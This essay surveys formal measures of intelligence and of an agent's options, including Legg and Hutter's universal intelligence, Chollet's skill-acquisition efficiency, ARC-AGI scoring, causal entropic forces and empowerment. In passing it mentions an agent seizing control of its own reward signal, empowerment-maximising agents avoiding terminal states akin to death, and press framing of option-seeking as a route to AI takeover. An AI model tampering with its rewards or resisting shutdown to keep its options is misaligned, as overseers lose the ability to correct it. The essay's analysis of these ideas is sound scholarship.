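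A practical test could approximate the score by running an agent in a large sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that accounts for running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, does this for sequence puzzles. The continuation of a, d, g, j, for instance, has a complexity of 9. People have taken the test with plausible results, but it covers prediction and not action.

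The dependence on the reference machine is more serious. Suppose we describe the same three environments on a computer that has chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit and the button games take 4 and 6. The chess program now scores 0.5 and the better of the two learners scores 0.07, which reverses the ranking. A standard theorem says that switching machines can increase K by at most the length of a translator program, because we can always put the translator in front of the original program. That length hardly matters for a description of a million bits. But in Legg and Hutter's formula K is an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

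Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be when the machines need not be simple. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives a very large weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. When measured with a suitable machine of this kind, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI built around a suitably chosen machine can also score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely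 subjective".

They also call these rigged machines unnatural, which suggests allowing only natural ones. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal relied on a stable set of probabilities based on how easily machines can simulate one another, but no such set exists. Another would require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. A rigged machine can also have a short translator. If a machine is rigged to make AIXI stick to a policy whenever that policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum, a translator of only 10 bits is enough to run ordinary programs on it.

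I think the formula is still useful for comparing agents on a stated machine, much as optimisation power is useful once we state a baseline. It doesn't give a scale independent of the choice of machine.

The formula also measures only success at obtaining reward. Legg and Hutter use a reward signal because an agent needs a way to learn its goal and we cannot assume that it understands language, just as people use treats to teach dogs tricks. But a system that ignores the signal and pursues its own goal will usually score badly, however good it is at achieving that goal. Leike and Hutter note that getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest, since inverting the rewards turns the best reward-seeker into the worst. The agents with the highest and lowest scores would be equally capable.

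Legg and Hutter accept that a more accurate model would separate the agent, the environment and a goal system that interprets what happens. If the agent had full control of its rewards, its best strategy would be to give itself the maximum reward, which they compare to taking drugs. Optimisation power has an advantage here because it can rank outcomes by the system's actual preferences, provided that an observer can work them out.

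### Cost: efficient optimisation

Legg and Hutter's measure ignores how much computation an agent uses, so an agent could score highly by looking up prepared answers in an impossibly large table. Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization" does take resources into account. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a discussion page for his essay of 28 October 2008, one must divide optimisation power by the resources needed, or by the amount of optimisation that already went into the system.

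Hanson raised one reason for doing so in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Natural selection provides another reason. It has produced wings, eyes and immune systems, so it has both optimisation power and breadth. But in a follow-up essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and as many experiments would produce something far better, and that a measure of intelligence should reflect this.

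Simple division gives strange results, however. Yudkowsky imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he suspects that the second is much better designed. A comparison with random guessing supports him. If a program can make and check each guess in one operation, it needs about 2⁴⁰ guesses on average, or 1.1 trillion, to hit a 40-bit target, so the first mind is hardly better than guessing. With two trillion operations, guessing would reach about 41 bits, while the second mind reaches 80, a target more than 500 billion times smaller.

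Problems with equally small targets can also differ in difficulty, and a smaller target can even be easier to hit. A commenter on the essay compares two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. The first is to make all the bits the same. Only two outputs qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. The second is to produce a pleasant song as an MP3 file. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, yet the commenter considers this task obviously harder. Yudkowsky replies that the first task seems easy because we immediately think of a short program that does it. He says it is harder than the song for someone who can only submit random guesses and learn whether they are right. The commenter answers that the first task would again be much easier if the checker gave graded feedback. I think the commenter is right that difficulty depends on what the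 solver can find out along the way, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

Dividing optimisation power by the resources used also requires a common unit for those resources. Computing time and memory, for example, can only be added together using an exchange rate. Economists can use market prices, but these don't help us measure the intelligence of an entire economy, because they depend on the judgement of the people who trade, which is part of what we are trying to assess. Some resources don't come in interchangeable units at all. Yudkowsky asks how much someone has used up by drawing on a thousand different memories to write an essay.

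Hanson proposes replacing Yudkowsky's division with a production function, which describes how output changes as each input changes. Yudkowsky doubts that this solves the problem of valuing inputs and outputs, but he admits that his own division is "handwaving". He says he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This ordering can't rank two systems if one does better with few resources and the other with many. A threshold for superintelligence would therefore need to specify the amount of resources.

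Legg and Hutter think the definition of intelligence should not mention resource use. They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, mentioning them adds nothing. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they used so much computation. Similarly, if a rat had human-level abilities, we would not call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. This seems to match how people use the word. The rat's brain would be remarkably efficient, but efficiency is separate from what the brain can do. Natural selection's main weakness is that it needs millions of years, so it is better to compare performance within a fixed time.

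### Work per unit of information

Physics offers a way to avoid choosing an exchange rate, because every computer and brain is a physical system. Fagan (2025), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a ratio:

χ = W / I

W is the work that the agent causes in its surroundings, compared with what would have happened if it had been passive. An avalanche that was already on its way therefore doesn't count towards W. I is the information that the agent processes irreversibly, by merging distinct states and losing track of which one it was in, as a computer does when it overwrites its memory. Fagan measures I in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at about room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

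This ratio would produce some odd rankings. Fagan wants W to include large effects of small interventions, such as flipping one bit that triggers a large automated action. A detonator that erases a single bit (0.69 nats) and sets off a kilogram of TNT, releasing about 4.2 million joules, would therefore score roughly 6 million joules per nat. A chess computer that overwrites a trillion bits before moving a wooden piece would score far less than a billionth of a joule per nat.

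Fagan allows us to count only the work that serves a chosen goal, but this doesn't help if the goal is to demolish a building. The theory may also make things worse by drawing an agent's boundary partly to maximise the ratio. If an engineer spends a month planning a demolition and then presses a button, this seems to favour counting the button as the agent and leaving out the engineer, whose thinking only adds to the information processed.

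In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) similarly criticises Fagan's ratio for measuring a system's effect on the world and not the quality of its internal model. Djordjevic would instead count the information inside a system that helps it to predict and control what matters to it. In his toy example, three agents see two bits, one that indicates the right action and one that is noise. The first agent learns the rule, the second memorises every combination, and the third memorises the noise. The first two are always right in training and hold one bit of useful information each. But the first needs less energy to acquire it (a theoretical minimum of 16 units, against 24 for the second). It also succeeds in all the new environments in a range, while the second succeeds in 54% of them.

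This example also shows why Djordjevic separates capability from efficiency, which he measures as the useful information gained divided by the energy dissipated. A fully trained system that has stopped learning gains no useful information, so its efficiency is zero, even though it may be very capable.

### Learning: skill relative to what went in

Psychologists disagreed about whether intelligence is ability or the capacity to learn before computers existed. Legg and Hutter quote H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity" and ask whether a young child, who learns quickly, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more. Fast learning raises an agent's score on their own formula, because a slow learner misses rewards while it experiments. But an agent that already has the answers can get the same score without learning. Leike and Hutter note that a program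 could score well by memorising what AIXI would do for a large enough number of steps.

The AI researcher François Chollet tries to remove that credit. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking account of three things:

- priors, which are the knowledge built into the system at the start;
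- experience, which is the data and practice it receives;
- generalisation difficulty, which reflects how far the tasks go beyond what its priors and experience have prepared it for.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies this to the speed of acquiring skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required. Chollet corrects for these because unlimited priors or experience can produce high skill at any number of tasks with almost no ability to generalise.

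The delivery robot that follows a table of sixty entries can optimise well and still score low. It may deliver the parcel from every state where that is possible, so no robot in the building has more optimisation power. But the engineer worked out every entry, and the robot has learned nothing. Deep Blue is a similar case.

Practice can replace built-in knowledge in the same way. Suppose one robot succeeds in 95% of deliveries after 10,000 practice runs, and another succeeds in 90% after 20. The first is the better optimiser, but the second gained far more skill per run. Skill per run can mislead, though, because the first robot may also have reached 90% after 20 runs and then kept practising. A fairer comparison gives both systems the same priors and experience and measures which ends up with more skill, which is how Chollet explains the idea informally.

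The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. This doubt is especially relevant to superintelligence, because a machine that had already mastered every science might have little skill left to acquire, and it would be strange to count that against it. Chollet's measure also brings back the comparison with humans, since he argues that we should compare general AI with human intelligence on the basis of similar prior knowledge.

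### One model, two scores

Chollet's ideas led to a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In the first, the solver uses a few examples to work out a rule for transforming coloured grids. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI approaches scored below 20% on it until 2024. Later, a model with only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) scored 45%, and one with 76,000 scored between 20% and 34%. Both models are tiny by current standards, so size alone does not explain success on the test.

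The newest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), replaces the puzzles with small games. A player receives no instructions and has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan. The games use no language and assume only basic knowledge that all people have. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early preview that ranked programs by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. A program could take up to 96,000 steps per game, which allowed extensive trial and error. The full version includes efficiency in the score by comparing the number of actions with human results. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's earlier technical report, calls efficiency fundamental to measuring intelligence.

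In the foundation's tests, humans could solve every game, while the best AI systems of March 2026 scored below 1%.

A score can also depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, manages what stays in its context and carries out its actions. For example, a model might score 60% with the standard harness that every other model uses and 95% with one that its developer designed for it.

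Changing the harness adds 35 percentage points. Whether this makes the agent better or the test easier depends on where we draw the line between them. If the agent is everything that chooses the actions, the harness is part of it, and 95% is the score of a larger system. If the agent is only the model, the harness is part of its environment, and the model was tested in two different environments. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) similarly treats an ARC-AGI-3 game as a different environment when its description is changed or its images are left out, even if the underlying task is the same.

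Both numbers are valid, but the lower one is better for comparing models and the higher one for judging what people can build with this model. Under Chollet's definition, we also need to know how much knowledge of such games the harness contains, because that should count among the system's priors. Training matters for the same reason, since the score counts the actions a system takes in a game but not its earlier practice on similar games. If a new model scores higher than an old one, part of the gain may therefore come from better preparation, and we can't work out how much from the scores alone.

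A score near 100% also leaves almost no room for higher scores, so the test can show that a system has caught up with people at these games but not how far it has surpassed them.

### What the proposed definition includes

The proposed definition doesn't explicitly include any of the three corrections. It requires a goal-directed process, but that process may have a single goal in a single domain. The clause about options doesn't guarantee breadth, because options can multiply inside a narrow domain, as when a chess player moves its pieces to squares from which they have more moves. Still, a system with more options can often serve more goals, and one could also define intelligence by success at the means that most goals share, such as gaining resources.

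The definition leaves out the resources a process uses, so one that tries every possibility for a billion years qualifies as easily as one that finds the answer in a minute.

The definition comes closest to covering learning, because it requires self-improvement. But it requires only that a system get better, whereas Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns how much experience and prior knowledge the system needs to do so. A robot that tests a million random route planners overnight improves itself while learning very inefficiently. Conversely, a machine that picks up any new game in minutes by a method it never changes would not count as improving itself on the stricter, recursive reading.

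A chess program that trains by playing against itself and mobilises its pieces could meet all three conditions of the proposed definition without being able to play draughts.

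## How to measure the options open to an agent

A chess program that prefers positions with more available moves is maximising its mobility. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, note that mobility is a powerful rule of thumb in some strategy games, such as Othello. But mobility counts moves separately even when they have the same result. A robot in a corridor can push, pull or ram a locked door, and all three moves leave it in the corridor.

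A count of options therefore has to specify what it counts. The delivery robot can reach a finite number of places, but it has unlimited routes because it can drive up and down the corridor any number of times. Counting routes requires a horizon, which is a limit on the number of moves or the amount of time considered. The horizon also affects the count of places. If the nearest upstairs room is four moves away, the lift key adds nothing to a count with a three-move horizon.

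Whether an agent has expanded its options also depends on the baseline. Suppose the robot's battery is about to run out, and it goes to the charging room and plugs itself in. It can then reach five places, as many as before, so it has gained nothing compared with the past. If it had done nothing, it would have been stuck in one place, so it has gained four compared with inaction. But if it had also taken the lift key beside the charger, it could have reached three more rooms upstairs, so it has lost three compared with that choice.

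Causal path entropy and empowerment are two measures with a defined quantity to count and a defined time horizon. Each gives every state a number but doesn't specify a baseline to compare it with. In practice, an agent that follows either measure compares the states it could move to next and accepts a loss of options if every alternative is worse, like the robot in the flooded building.

### A force towards varied futures

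A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have many more ways to be crumpled than straight. Physicists call this an entropic force. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread, so eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits and a single certain outcome has none. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) applies the same idea to a system's possible futures, defining a force that pushes the system towards states from which its future could unfold in more varied ways.

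The calculation has four steps:

1. Consider every path that the system might follow from its present state during the next τ seconds. A path is a full record of positions and momenta over that time.
2. Give each path the probability that the system would follow it, given the random disturbances it meets.
3. Calculate the entropy of this distribution, which is the causal path entropy, S_c.
4. Find the direction in which a small change to the present state raises S_c fastest, and push the system that way.

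In symbols, the entropy of a present state X and the force at the current state X₀ are

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀.

The integral runs over all paths x(t) that start from x(0), and Boltzmann's constant, k_B, converts the result into physical units. The gradient, ∇S_c, gives the direction in which S_c increases fastest and how steep that increase is. T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the force and is unrelated to how hot the system is.

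Wissner-Gross and Freer list three cases in which the force disappears: when the horizon τ shrinks to zero, when the dynamics are the same everywhere, and when the system and its surroundings are deterministic. The last case is surprising for a measure of options, because a robot facing five open doors in a perfectly predictable world has a path entropy of zero, since it will follow only one path. The measure needs randomness to provide the variety that would otherwise come from an agent's choices. In the simulations, a heat bath provides this randomness by giving the moving parts random kicks at short intervals.

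### The four simulations

The simplest simulation is of a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force pushes it to the centre, the point farthest from the walls, where random motion can take it along the greatest variety of paths. If the particle only diffused, its average position would also drift to the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

In the cart-and-pole simulation, a pole hangs down from a cart and the force acts only on the cart. The cart swings the pole up and then keeps it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the cart can easily send an upright pole to any other angle. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through many angles, but always in one direction, which would reduce the variety of its momenta.

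The other two simulations imitate tests that researchers have given to animals, including chimpanzees, crows and elephants. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc stands for the animal. A small disc sits inside a tube that is too narrow for the large one, and another small disc lies outside. Under the entropic force, the large disc knocks the loose disc into the tube. This frees the trapped disc, which the large disc can then push around as well.

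The cooperation puzzle has two large discs in separate compartments, each with a handle. A string connects the handles and runs round a bar that holds an object out of reach. Each disc follows its own entropic force. The discs line up and push down on their handles together, which pulls the object to where both can touch it.

Wissner-Gross and Freer gave no reward for balancing the pole or fetching the object, but they specified the walls, the noise, the laws of motion, which parts the force acts on, and the force's strength and horizon. Interesting behaviour appeared only when the energy of the forcing exceeded the energy of the system's own motion, such as the energy needed to lift the pole. The horizon also had to be longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle. For the cooperation puzzle, they chose masses and drag forces that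 made pulling together far more effective than pulling alone, and starting positions that required the discs to time their pushes.

The result also depends on what the measure counts. Path entropy covers every moving part of the system, so a freed object adds its own possible movements to the total. If the measure covered only the places the large disc could occupy, freeing the small disc would raise the total much less.

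### Objections to the force

The physicist Hilbert Kappen (2013) argues in *Comment: Causal entropic forces* that the formula gives no force at all in the systems that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe. For example, a puck might receive a random kick to the left or right every second, with equal chances. Over ten seconds there are 1,024 equally likely sequences of kicks. Each produces a different path, so the path entropy is 10 bits. A slope would bend the paths but wouldn't change their number or probabilities. The path entropy is therefore the same wherever the puck starts, so its gradient is zero.

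Kappen's proof covers the general case in discrete time. When each step depends only on the present state, the path entropy is the sum of the entropies that each step adds. If the noise is normally distributed, the entropy of each step depends only on the noise's covariance matrix, which describes how large the noise is in each direction. If the noise is the same in every state, the path entropy is the same for every starting state, however short the time steps are.

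Wissner-Gross and Freer rely on walls to make the entropy differ from place to place. Kappen replies that elastic walls don't do this, because a path that bounces is the mirror image of the path that would have continued without the wall. The bouncing path also doesn't merge with another path, since the particle leaves the wall with its momentum reversed. Absorbing walls could make the entropy depend on position, but the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls, and Wissner-Gross and Freer state that their collisions are elastic.

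In continuous time, the problem is instead that the path entropy diverges as the time steps shrink towards zero. One can use relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those it would follow under some reference dynamics. Relative entropy can vary with the starting state and might produce the reported force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify the reference. Here that omission affects whether the quantity is well defined, as well as how we interpret it.

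Kappen acknowledges that his proof fails if we track only some of the moving parts, because the motion of those parts then no longer depends on their present state alone. This might explain the tool-use and cooperation results, though Wissner-Gross and Freer don't mention it as a requirement, and it wouldn't explain the particle or the pole. The simulated objects did move, so if Kappen is right, something other than the stated formula must have caused the motion.

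One can also define the entropy in a way that Kappen's argument doesn't affect. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) gives every available future path the same probability, as physicists do with the microscopic states of a gas in equilibrium. Suppose animals reach a fork where one branch leads to three exits and the other to one. If the animals spread evenly over the exits, three quarters of them take the first branch. Under this definition, blocking an exit lowers the entropy, because the probabilities don't come from the dynamics. But someone has to decide what counts as a separate path. Dividing the single exit into three doorways, for example, would send half the animals down that branch.

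Enrique Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, mainly claims priority, comparing the formulas with ones he published about a decade earlier for a simpler model, an elastic body made of non-interacting particles. He also calls the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true", because his model offers an alternative explanation. Neither point addresses whether the force is zero.

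Other critics focused more on the claims about intelligence. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* reported the conjecture that intelligent behaviour in general arises from an agent's effort to keep its future freedom of action. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* pointed out that this reverses the usual science-fiction story, in which computers become intelligent and then try to take over the world. If the drive to control the future came first and produced intelligence, the clause about options would be the most important part of the proposed definition.

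The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in the *New Yorker* that the right behaviour emerges only if someone sets up the simulation suitably. They saw no general method for applying the theory to real problems, and no results beyond a few toy problems. The science writer Philip Ball had defended the paper against them. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) partly withdrew this defence after watching a video that Wissner-Gross had made for his start-up, Entropica. He still considered the paper interesting and sober, but concluded that Marcus and Davis were mainly criticising claims made outside it.

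Marcus and Davis's criticism would stand even if the mathematics were correct. Every measure of options requires someone to specify the system, so this requirement doesn't count against path entropy in particular. But four small simulations are weak evidence for a general theory of intelligence, especially when the designers set one up so that only well-timed cooperation would succeed. Kappen's objection, by contrast, is to the formula itself. If it is correct, the formula doesn't measure options, but keeping options open could still be important for intelligence.

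### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had proposed another measure, empowerment, in 2005. It treats the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. Imagine someone who can send a message only by choosing the agent's next n actions, to a recipient who sees only what the agent's sensors register afterwards. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that can get through on average. In the language of information theory, it is the capacity of the channel from actions to later observations:

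empowerment = max over p(A) of [H(O) − H(O | A)]

A is the sequence of n actions and O is the observation that follows it. H(O) is the entropy of the observations, or how varied they are. H(O | A) is the uncertainty about the observation that remains once we know the actions. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the action sequences, including ways the agent would never behave, so an agent that sits still can have high empowerment.

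In a deterministic world, knowing the actions removes all uncertainty, so H(O | A) is zero. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart.

An agent on a square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. Moving into a wall leaves it in place. Over three steps it has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 action sequences, but many of them end in the same cell. If it starts in the open, it can reach 25 cells, so its empowerment is log₂(25), or 4.64 bits. If it starts in a corner, it can reach only 10, which gives 3.32 bits. The table also shows the results if we count distinct routes, not just final cells.

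| Starting position | Final cells | Bits | Distinct routes | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 25 | 4.64 | 125 | 6.97 |
| Against one wall | 16 | 4.00 | 75 | 6.23 |
| In a corner | 10 | 3.32 | 43 | 5.43 |

The standard definition uses only the agent's final cell. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the whole trajectory and lets the agent adjust its later actions to what it observes along the way. The value under this version cannot exceed the number of steps times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. For three steps and five actions, the limit is 6.97 bits, which the agent reaches in open space.

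Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe an early experiment with the same five actions in a 10 × 10 maze. Over five steps, empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the most confined cells to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells) in the best connected. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze, so the agent could learn something about the whole maze from its next five steps. Salge and colleagues warn that this fails if the world beyond the agent's horizon is unlike the world within it.

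### Sensors, noise and the horizon

Empowerment counts only differences that the agent can perceive. In another experiment that Salge and colleagues describe, a box sits in the middle of an open grid. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. If the agent can also perceive the box, empowerment rises near it, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. A box that cannot be moved lowers empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's moves, whether or not the agent can perceive it.

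An agent can therefore gain empowerment without being able to do anything new. The agent that starts to perceive the box causes the same changes in the world as before, but can now tell them apart. If we measure options this way, a self-improving system could meet the third condition of the proposed definition by fitting itself with a camera. There is some reason to count this as a gain, since control that an agent cannot detect is hard to use, but it isn't what most people would mean by having more options.

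Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to guide the simulated evolution of sensors. Their agent moved on a grid around a source that gave off a signal, and it could have up to 20 detectors. When the agent started within 11 cells of the source, the best detectors formed a cluster that roughly registered the source's position. When it started 12 or more cells away, they formed an arc that registered only the source's direction. Empowerment can therefore be used to compare quite different bodies, and any test of whether a self-modifying agent has gained options would need to make such comparisons.

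Noise lowers empowerment even when it leaves every outcome possible. Suppose that after the three steps on the open grid, a gust has a 50% chance of dropping the agent in one of the 25 cells at random. The agent now ends up in its chosen cell 52% of the time and in each of the other 24 cells 2% of the time. All 25 cells are still within reach, but 3.20 bits of uncertainty about the final cell remain after the agent chooses an action sequence. Empowerment therefore falls from 4.64 bits to 1.44, and it would be zero if the gust always came.

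The effect of noise also depends on whether the agent can react to it. The usual calculation is open-loop, meaning the agent commits to all n actions in advance. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a grid in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square. The square is patterned like a chessboard, and the safe actions differ between the two colours. A wrong action sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Because of noise, an agent that follows a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on. Open-loop empowerment is therefore very small in the square, and an agent guided by it stays in the corridor. An agent that checked its position before each action could use the square safely, so the open-loop measure underestimates its options there.

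With a one-step horizon, an agent in a small room with walls one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. With a longer horizon, their empowerment differs. Klyubin and colleagues note that in a uniform grid empowerment grows only logarithmically with the horizon, but that it jumps when the horizon first reaches something the agent can manipulate. A robot would therefore seek out the lift key only if its horizon were long enough to reach it.

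A very long horizon removes the differences again. With 100 steps in the 10 × 10 maze, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log₂(100), or 6.64 bits, everywhere, and no action can change it. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that they see no structure in the world worth acting on. This is a serious problem for a definition of superintelligence, because an agent that could already bring about every state it can perceive would have the most options possible, so none of its choices could expand them.

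A terminal state, such as death, is one that the agent can never leave. Every action then has the same result, so there is only one reachable outcome and empowerment is log₂(1) = 0. The same applies to the delivery robot in the cellar if we count only its location. Salge and colleagues say that zero is equivalent to death from the standpoint of empowerment, and that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural reason to avoid it. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, point out that such agents should also avoid paths that lead towards terminal states. But an agent can have zero empowerment without being in a terminal state. For example, a healthy agent locked in a cupboard for ten minutes scores zero over a five-minute horizon if its sensors register only which room it is in.

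### Variety and control

Path entropy counts variety from any source, whereas empowerment counts only variety that the agent's actions control. Suppose the wind moves a leaf across the open grid, with an equal chance of each of the five moves. Over three steps the leaf has 125 equally likely routes, so its path entropy is 6.97 bits. Its empowerment is zero because it has no actions. Now suppose there is no wind, and a robot has already chosen its route. Its path entropy is zero because it is certain to take that route, but its empowerment is 4.64 bits.

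The formula for empowerment shows the difference. Alex Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes it as maximising the variety of observations while keeping them controllable. H(O) measures the variety, and subtracting H(O | A) removes the part that the actions don't explain. The two measures are still related. Kiefer reports that generalising empowerment and letting the agent act only at the first moment gives a controlled version of causal entropic forcing. Salge and colleagues also regard Wissner-Gross and Freer's principle as a possible simpler forerunner of empowerment, if someone can derive the physics behind it.

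The maximum occupancy principle, which Kiefer also discusses, rewards an agent for varied actions and varied results. One part of the reward is the entropy of the next state given the present state and the action. This entropy measures the variety in results that the action doesn't control, so an agent that gives it a large weight would seek out unpredictable places.

Empowerment fits the proposed definition better, because the definition refers to a process "whose choices" expand its options. A storm makes a city's future more varied without giving the storm, or anyone in the city, more choices. Empowerment doesn't measure how useful the options are, but POWER does, by averaging how well an agent could do from a state over many possible goals.

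An agent that maximises either measure can balance a pole on a cart. In Klyubin and colleagues' experiment, the agent could push the cart one way or the other with a force of 10 newtons. They calculated its empowerment over all 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes. The agent observed only the pole's angle, divided into 101 ranges. Beyond a critical angle, empowerment dropped abruptly to zero, because the pole would fall whatever the agent did. An agent that always chose the push leading to the highest expected empowerment kept the pole balanced, although nobody had given it that goal.

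A pole that leaned to one side while swinging quickly back towards the vertical had up to 0.07 bits more than an upright pole, but the agent could not reach those states and stay in them.

This result makes the pole simulation weaker evidence for path entropy in particular, since a different measure produces the same behaviour. It also shows how much the choice of sensor contributes. Klyubin and colleagues gave the agent no goal, but they decided that the pole's angle counted. Salge and colleagues acknowledge the more general limit that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek a state people want it to reach unless that state also has high empowerment.

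### Calculating empowerment in larger worlds

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions, there are 125 sequences over three steps but 9,765,625 over ten. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) compares empowerment with maximum occupancy in a grid of four rooms, over at most five steps. The nine actions available in central cells still give up to 59,049 sequences. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes this growth, but also that the calculation is exact for a fixed horizon and treats each state separately.

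One remedy Salge and colleagues describe is to keep only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment, and then extend those from their end points. A little noise helps favour sequences that end far apart, because it makes neighbouring end points harder to distinguish. Without noise, two sequences that end in neighbouring cells count as much as two that end far apart.

In a continuous world, the number of options also depends on how finely we measure. A robot that can stop anywhere along a one-metre line has infinitely many positions to choose from, so its empowerment is infinite unless noise blurs the result. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds sensor noise partly for this reason. For mobile agents with deterministic motion, *C-STEP* (2026) shows that adding the same small amount of noise everywhere doesn't affect which states score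 highest. Halving the noise adds one bit to every score. We can therefore say that one state offers more options than another, but the number of bits means little by itself. A definition that set a threshold in bits would have the same problem as one based on optimisation power.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) calculates three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that can pick up passengers and whose moves sometimes go wrong. The values range from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to about 5 to 16 equally likely, fully controlled outcomes. Empowerment is higher where a passenger is waiting, and up to two steps away, because from there the taxi can affect the passenger as well as its own position.

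Much of the work from 2026 adapts the definition to agents that have limited resources, must act in real time or share their world with others. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) counts only action sequences that the agent can complete with its initial budget. If the agent on the open grid has enough charge for only one move in its three steps, it can end in any of five cells instead of 25, and its empowerment is 2.32 bits instead of 4.64. This matches ordinary judgement better than the original definition, since we would hardly call a place an option if we lacked the energy to reach it.

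*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) is about robots that must act while they calculate. Earlier controllers used one set of random actions to measure empowerment and another to control the robot. The new method considers variations on the robot's planned actions, so the same calculation can serve both purposes.

When several agents share a world, each one's options depend on what the others do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* therefore calculates a person's empowerment for a given policy of the robot sharing their environment. Salge and colleagues report some simulations in which one agent could gain empowerment only by reducing another's, and others in which every agent pursued its own empowerment and all ended up with plenty of it. Measuring an agent's options under the proposed definition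 therefore requires specifying how the other agents will behave.

### Whether the agent needs a world model

To calculate its own empowerment, an agent needs to know how likely each observation is after each sequence of actions. That information is a world model, at least for the horizon being considered. Wissner-Gross and Freer likewise suggest that an agent could estimate its entropic force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of its world. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that agents that have to survive for a long time in a changing environment need a model that can predict when terminal states are approaching.

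An agent can estimate its empowerment without a theory of how the world works. Klyubin and colleagues also measured empowerment on a Sony AIBO, a robot dog. Every two seconds the robot tilted its head to a random angle and recorded the distance reading from an infrared sensor. For part of the experiment there was a book in front of it. After 1,000 actions, they could estimate empowerment from the recorded data alone, and the value was higher when the calculation took account of whether the book was there. A record of how the robot's readings depended on its actions in each situation was enough, without any concept of a book. Trying actions at random is risky where there are terminal states, because the agent may enter one before it has learned what to avoid.

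An agent can also act as if it were maximising its options without calculating them. Klyubin and colleagues' pole controller can be written as a map that gives the better push for each combination of angle and angular speed, with 301 values of each. If an engineer stores this map in the cart, the cart only has to look up each push, as the delivery robot does with its table of sixty entries. Similarly, Salge and colleagues hypothesise that evolution produced organisms that behave as if they maximised empowerment, which would not require the organisms to compute it.

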